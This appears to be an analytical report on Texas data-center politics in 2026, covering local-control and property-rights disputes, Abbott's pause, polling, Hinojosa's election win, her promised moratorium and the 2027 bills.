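Comanche Circle comes close to this case. Residents fear for their aquifer. The developer has called their fears overblown and disputed the water figure in the local water board's minutes. The Crawfords' county and Hood County belong to different groundwater districts, the local bodies that regulate wells.

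A limit on pumping would suit the problem better than a veto for every worried neighbor, which would go too far because a fear can be mistaken. Both counties would be able to read the meters, and the data center would have to pump less if water levels in nearby wells fell. The limit would protect the neighbors whether or not they had consented.

### A landowner who wants to sell

RCM Hill had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for more than $80 million, or about $100,000 an acre, which is many times the usual price of ranchland. If a county blocks the data center to protect the neighbors' view, a rancher who was about to retire on the sale may lose most of that money.

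This is the best case for the property-rights objection, and the usual reply only partly answers it. Owning land has never included a right to harm the people next door, and Texas cities routinely restrict what owners can build without paying them. The rancher would also keep the land and could still ranch it. The US Supreme Court held in 2002 that a temporary building moratorium does not automatically require compensation.

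But a rule that exists before the contract is different from one that officials adopt to defeat it. With a published setback or noise limit, the rancher and the buyer can know what the land can be used for. Hood County's 10 percent rule, if Long described its purpose correctly, is closer to an undeclared ban. A county with real zoning power would have less need for such workarounds.

### A cheap site that a town refuses

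Hood County's Red and Yellow projects would sit beside two existing power plants, where new power lines might cost less. If a community refuses a site like that, customers elsewhere may have to pay for more expensive lines to another site.

Bettencourt objects more broadly to local control. He told The Texas Tribune that if 254 counties and 1,000 cities all set their own rules, "stuff would never get built". Joanne Carcamo, a Hood County resident, replied that lawmakers who don't represent the county shouldn't decide its right to clean water and a peaceful community, according to Public Citizen. Bettencourt's prediction looks too strong, because Texas cities already have different zoning codes and build a great deal. It would be more convincing if nearly every community refused data centers, which could happen because people can want AI services and still want the buildings somewhere else.

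Suppose that, on the invented grid used earlier, a town's refusal moves the ranch project from a site needing $10 million a year of shared upgrades to one needing $50 million. Other customers would pay $40 million a year more, or about $2 per home. If the town has 4,000 homes, the state could offer it $10 million a year, or $2,500 per home, to accept the project, and everyone else would still save $30 million a year compared with moving it.

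If the town still says no, its residents probably value the quiet more than the other customers value the saving, and there seems to be little reason for the state to overrule them for $2 a home. Overruling them could be justified if refusals threatened the power supply. If PUCT made developers pay for all their upgrades, the developer would pay the extra $40 million and could make the town an offer directly.

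Companies have already spent $340 million on rural Texas projects to build local goodwill, according to The Texas Tribune's *Data Centers in Texas*. A donation differs from the offer above because the company decides what to give, and the town can't bargain by withholding its consent.

### Whether Abbott proposed any new local powers

Abbott's June 10 letter gave counties no new authority, and neither would any of the six changes he promised to seek from the Legislature. His setback and noise rules would address some of the neighbors' complaints, but the state would write those rules. A community would gain no new power to refuse a project that complied with every rule. Pennsylvania's governor, by contrast, had made local approval a condition of building permits.

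Hood County's commissioners asked Abbott in February to call a special session on data centers, but he did not. By August he was telling companies to get approval, although most counties had no legal way to withhold it.

Only the Legislature can change that. Public Citizen (2026) asked it in August to give counties more authority. Cody Vasut, a Republican state representative whose district includes part of Brazoria County, has promised a bill for 2027 that would let counties regulate large developments affecting health, safety or noise. His previous version never reached the House floor.

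## How Texas officials divided and what the election changed

Vasut and Bettencourt, both Republicans, disagreed over county powers before Abbott and Trump split over data centers. In May 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that rural Republican legislators tended to raise more concerns about the industry, while urban ones generally supported it or kept quieter.

### Planned sites in Republican districts

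The Tribune counted at least 82 data centers, planned or under construction, in state House districts that voted for Trump and elected a Republican representative in 2024. That was nearly 60 percent of the sites in its analysis. Republicans won 88 of the 150 House seats that year, or 59 percent, so Republican districts had about their proportional share of the sites.

The percentage is also based on only about 140 sites. By June 8, Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford (2026) had identified at least 248 planned projects in *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they’re going*. The additional projects could raise or lower the percentage.

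Even a proportional share caused trouble for the party, because many of the sites were in rural areas where it relies on loyal voters. Rena Schroeder, a Republican since her teens, lives near a data center that OpenAI is building in Milam County. In March she asked a Republican precinct meeting to propose a ban at the party's state convention. The other attendees would accept only regulations, so she left the party.

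### Where the officials stood

Nearly 100 Republican legislators from Texas visited the White House in March 2026, and officials told them the administration wanted more data centers in the state. Bettencourt found the argument persuasive. He told the Tribune that growth was "key to keeping the Texas miracle alive" and that opponents were short-sighted because they feared change.

Representative Wes Virdell, whose district includes part of the Hill Country, wrote on Facebook that he left the same visit with the impression that "our concerns fell on deaf ears". He and other members had warned the officials that Texas lacked the resources for so many data centers. His constituents also feared the high-voltage lines the data centers would bring.

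Helen Kerwin, a representative from rural Glen Rose, was also in the group. Three days earlier she had posted a letter asking Abbott for an "IMMEDIATE PAUSE" on large new data centers so the state could study their effects on water and the grid. Abbott ordered his own pause at least four months later. In April, Kerwin said people had misunderstood the letter as a call for restrictions. "The word 'regulation' scares me," she said, although she was open to a "guideline" limiting developers to closed-loop cooling.

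Some Republicans agreed with both sides. Representative David Cook of Mansfield called data centers "critical to national security", as Trump did, but also wanted counties to be able to pass moratoriums. A political committee funded by Meta spent nearly $174,000 supporting him, though he rejected its help. At a House hearing in March, John Smithee of Amarillo worried about the state's long-term water supply, while Will Metcalf of Conroe told an industry executive that a technology park in Conroe had a "great location" for a data center.

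Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, presided over the Senate and strongly influenced which bills it considered. In June 2024 he wrote on X that data centers and crypto miners "produce very few jobs" relative to the demands they place on the grid. For 2026 he told senators to weigh the industry's economic benefits against its effects on communities, water and power, and to examine the sales tax exemption. Dustin Burrows, the Republican speaker of the House, similarly told his chamber to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks.

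Ken Paxton, the attorney general and Republican candidate for US Senate, dealt with data centers mainly as a legal matter. He could respond to Hood County's question about moratoriums and PUCT's lawsuit over its records without saying whether Texas should build fewer data centers.

Among these officials, Bettencourt came closest to Trump's position, but he objected to local bans rather than to Abbott's audit. Abbott's harshest critics in Texas thought he had done too little. Sid Miller, the Republican agriculture commissioner, called the governor's promises on data centers "smoke and mirrors" and said Abbott was "listening to his donors", according to ABC News' *Texas Democrats see data centers as a winning issue* (2026).

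Abbott's press secretary called Miller "a sore loser". Miller did have a grievance, since he had lost his primary to a challenger Abbott supported. The Tribune reported in May that Abbott had received more than $2 million since 2025 from people and companies linked to technology and AI. Abbott had started the year with more than $100 million, so he could have afforded to lose those donations.

Hinojosa called for a halt to new approvals in July, before Abbott ordered the pause. She said data centers were "guzzling up all our water" and called the situation "the Wild West", the same phrase Vasut had used about development in the counties. In late October she told ABC News that she had not expected the issue to become so central to her campaign.

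### What the polls asked

The polls measured support for statewide limits separately from opposition to a nearby data center. *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026) describes a poll by the University of Texas and its Texas Politics Project. ABC News reported a poll it conducted with The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, and Kearney and Crooks reported the other two in the table.

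| Poll | Date in 2026 | Who answered | Subject | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Texas | August 5–13 | 1,200 registered Texas voters | Building a data center in their community | 57 percent opposed, 30 percent in favor |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October | Texans | New data centers in their communities | 69 percent opposed |
| University of Houston | October | Likely Texas voters | Limits on how many the state allows | 79 percent in favor |
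| NBC and SSRS exit poll | November election | Voters nationwide | A new data center in their community | 76 percent opposed |

In the August poll, 41 percent strongly opposed a local data center and 10 percent strongly favored one, with a margin of error of 2.83 percentage points. The higher figure in October does not prove that opposition grew, because different pollsters ran the two polls and questioned different groups.

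The highest figure in the table, 79 percent, is for statewide limits, although one might expect people to object more to a data center near their home. This is probably in part because "limits" is a mild word. A voter who would accept hundreds more data centers can still favor a limit, so the result doesn't mean that 79 percent wanted Hinojosa's moratorium.

None of these questions measured how much the issue affected people's votes. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published in election week came closer, finding that 42 percent of registered voters considered limiting the construction of AI data centers very important or their most important issue. That figure doesn't show how many put it first, since a voter can consider many issues very important.

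### The result on November 3

The Associated Press projected on election night that Hinojosa would win, and Abbott conceded (KXXV, *Rep. Hinojosa projected to beat incumbent Abbott in Texas governor race*, 2026). She was the first Democrat elected governor of Texas since 1990 (AP, *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset*, 2026). She had 56 percent of the votes counted so far that night (Radcliffe, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*, 2026).

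Abbott had won by more than 10 points in 2022 and led by 6 or 7 points in polls over the summer. Hinojosa had started the year with $3 million or $4 million and little name recognition outside her Austin district.

### Whether data centers cost Abbott the election

Abbott lost some votes over data centers. Daniel McCoslin, a lifelong Republican and Marine veteran in Centerville, told ABC News that a data center planned near his family's farm had motivated him to vote against the governor. Months earlier, after San Marcos rejected a data center in February, one of Abbott's aides had warned industry representatives that elected officials were "getting beat up for this", according to a person who described the conversation to the Tribune.

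Abbott lost because of data centers only if the issue changed enough votes to cover Hinojosa's margin. If she finished near 56 percent and Abbott won almost all the rest, about 6 percent of all voters, or roughly one in nine of her supporters, would have had to switch back to him for the result to change. That number would be smaller if later counting narrowed her lead.

The best evidence that so many switched comes from rural Texas. Webb (2026) reported in *How data centers and power lines could turn Texas governor's race blue* that by August, rural voters were angry with Abbott over new power lines as well as data centers. Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, said the day before the vote that data centers connected economic development to everyday concerns such as electric bills and water.

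Clayton Tucker won the race for state agriculture commissioner, which no Democrat had done since 1986, and called his promise to fight data centers critical to the win. He has an interest in crediting his platform, as winning politicians often do, but he campaigned among the ranchers whose votes are in question.

However, Democrats also won statewide offices that had little to do with data centers. *Trump Explodes at Loser Ally Hours After Endorsing Him* (Palmer, 2026) reports that James Talarico beat Paxton for the US Senate and Nathan Johnson won the race for attorney general. Elsewhere, Democrats took control of Congress and flipped governorships in Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Abbott could have lost in a national swing that large even if Texas had no data centers.

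Palmer attributes Hinojosa's rise to Talarico's popularity, Latino voters' anger over immigration policy and a backlash against Trump. The political scientist Calvin Jillson told Radcliffe that Abbott "did nothing in particular wrong" except be a visible Republican. Hinojosa's campaign also stressed schools, health care and abortion rights.

The timing gives some support to these explanations. Most respondents in the August poll already opposed a local data center, but Abbott still led Hinojosa in that poll. Opposition to data centers therefore can't explain her later rise unless it grew or began to matter more to voters. That may have happened, since she stressed the issue in the final weeks, but Trump's unpopularity could have caused the same rise.

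National evidence is also less clear than some headlines suggested. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favorable to AI. But Republicans were much friendlier to data centers than Democrats were on its scorecard, so in a bad year for Republicans, most defeated incumbents would have supported data centers even if no voter cared about the issue. A better test would compare Republicans in similar districts who held different views on data centers.

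*Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters, but that candidates often linked them to the cost of living. The two issues are hard to separate because a voter who blamed data centers for a higher electric bill might name affordability as the reason for voting Democratic.

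Data centers probably widened Abbott's defeat, but the national swing better explains why he lost. Data centers would look more important if county results showed that Abbott did worse than Paxton in counties where they were planned, but about as well elsewhere.

Trump's explanation was that Abbott had abandoned the party line. "He went back to his original formula," Trump wrote that night, without saying what the formula was. Palmer's account suggests Trump may have resented Abbott for a reason other than data centers. In October, after a New York Times poll showed Hinojosa three points ahead, Abbott said he was too busy to attend Trump's rally in San Antonio.

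### How unusual Texas was

Texas's turn against data centers was typical of the states that voted in 2026. The Associated Press reported that Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, reviewed 34 winning candidates for governor and found that 32 supported stronger regulation. Twelve supported bans or moratoriums. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local or state measures on data centers and backed restrictions in the vast majority, according to Bickerton.

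Republicans elsewhere campaigned on the issue too. In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate for governor, David Crowley, first opposed a moratorium and then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent.

Texas differed from other states mainly in the amount of planned construction and in how early its governor acted. Bickerton cites a CNN estimate that a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure would be in Texas. Abbott was one of the first Republican governors to stop new data centers from connecting to the grid.

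### What Hinojosa promised

Hinojosa's moratorium would stop new approvals and permits until the Legislature passed laws to protect Texans, but it is not entirely clear when it would end. Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, described it as lasting until lawmakers meet in January to pass protections. But Hinojosa told the television station KTAB before the election that it would remain "until we pass those laws".

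The difference could be large because the parties will split control of the Legislature. *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature* (Cobler, 2026) reported that Democrats will run the House and Republicans will keep the Senate. The session opens on January 12 and must end by May 31. If the Senate rejects her proposals, a moratorium that depends on new laws could last beyond the summer.

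She also made several promises about what those laws would contain. The table compares them with the powers that Texas officials have.

| Promise | Who would have to act | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop new approvals | PUCT and TCEQ, or the Legislature | Without a new law, the legal basis is as weak as Abbott's was |
| End all subsidies | The Legislature | Sites that already have exemptions may keep them |
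| Make companies prove that households won't pay more for power or water | PUCT for some grid costs, the Legislature for the rest | PUCT does not set the market price of electricity |
| End the use of nondisclosure agreements | The Legislature | A ban might not cover agreements already signed |
| Make water contracts unenforceable if they threaten a town's supply | The Legislature | The state and federal constitutions restrict laws that undo existing contracts |
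| Require skilled, licensed, union labor | The Legislature | Texas bars employers from refusing to hire people who are not in a union |
| Give Texans a say in whether data centers come | The Legislature | Republicans disagree about giving counties more power |

The labor requirement looks least likely to become law. A Republican Senate would have to weaken the state's right-to-work law, and federal labor law might still prevent Texas from imposing the requirement on private companies.

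Dan Diorio, a vice president of the Data Center Coalition, said the industry should expect winning candidates to try to keep their promises. But he warned that moratoriums could cost communities tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

### What she can do without the Legislature

After January 19, Hinojosa can write to PUCT and TCEQ as Abbott did. Her letters would have no more legal force than his, and she would have less leverage over the commissioners, whom he appointed. She can ask them to resign, but the Texas Constitution lets governors seek to remove only their own appointees.

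She can name a new chair from among each agency's commissioners, which would give her some influence over the agency's agenda. She can also nominate new members when seats open. *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* (Martin and Baddour, 2026) noted that the incoming leaders could appoint new environmental regulators. But her nominees need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so Republicans can block them. Because PUCT terms are staggered, she probably can't appoint a majority there before 2029 unless some members resign.

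The commissioners might still cooperate. PUCT carried out Abbott's pause without a court testing his authority, and some members may prefer to avoid a fight with a new governor. But she has no direct way to stop a grid connection if they refuse. Even if they cooperate, a developer who is denied a connection could challenge the decision in court on the same grounds as under Abbott.

Hinojosa has more formal power over legislation, though she can't make the Senate pass a bill. Lawmakers normally can't pass bills in the first 60 days of a session, but she can declare a data center bill an emergency and let them vote sooner. She can veto a bill she considers too weak, and the Democratic House makes an override very unlikely. If the session ends without a law, she can call a special session and choose its subject.

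Developers also have some time before she takes office on January 19, and TCEQ has already resumed reviewing permits. The halt she described to KTAB would apply to "any new permits" and would not cancel those issued before then, so developers have a strong reason to hurry.

### The bills for 2027

Ardary (2026) reported in *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session* that lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills on November 9, the day filing opened. The next day, Republican senator Joan Huffman announced a bill to repeal the tax exemptions for data centers, according to KXXV's *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026).

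Another Republican senator, Charles Perry of Lubbock, filed a bill to protect water resources and communities from the effects of data centers, as the Gilmer Mirror reported on November 14 in *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources* (2026). Cook had also promised a bill, similar to the one Vasut planned, that would give counties "reasonable authority" over data centers.

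Huffman's bill appears to have the best chance because Hinojosa wants to end the same exemptions and Huffman leads the committee that handles the state's finances. But the Texas Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House. If a repeal counts as raising revenue, House Democrats will need to pass their own version first. Bills on county powers face more opposition in the Senate, where Bettencourt wants one set of statewide rules.

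In December lawmakers received a new study projecting that data centers would generate $5.1 billion a year in local tax revenue by 2028 but keep billions more through tax breaks (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue*). Economists said the money could pay for more social services or reduce property tax bills.

Collecting the forecast $5.1 billion in local property taxes would require about $340 billion of taxable property at a combined local rate of 1.5 percent. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that is the cost of roughly 8.5 gigawatts of new data centers, well above the 5.9 gigawatts of large loads running in April 2026, so the forecast probably depends on construction continuing through 2027. A long moratorium could reduce that revenue, but repealing the state sales tax exemption would not affect it unless the repeal drove projects away.
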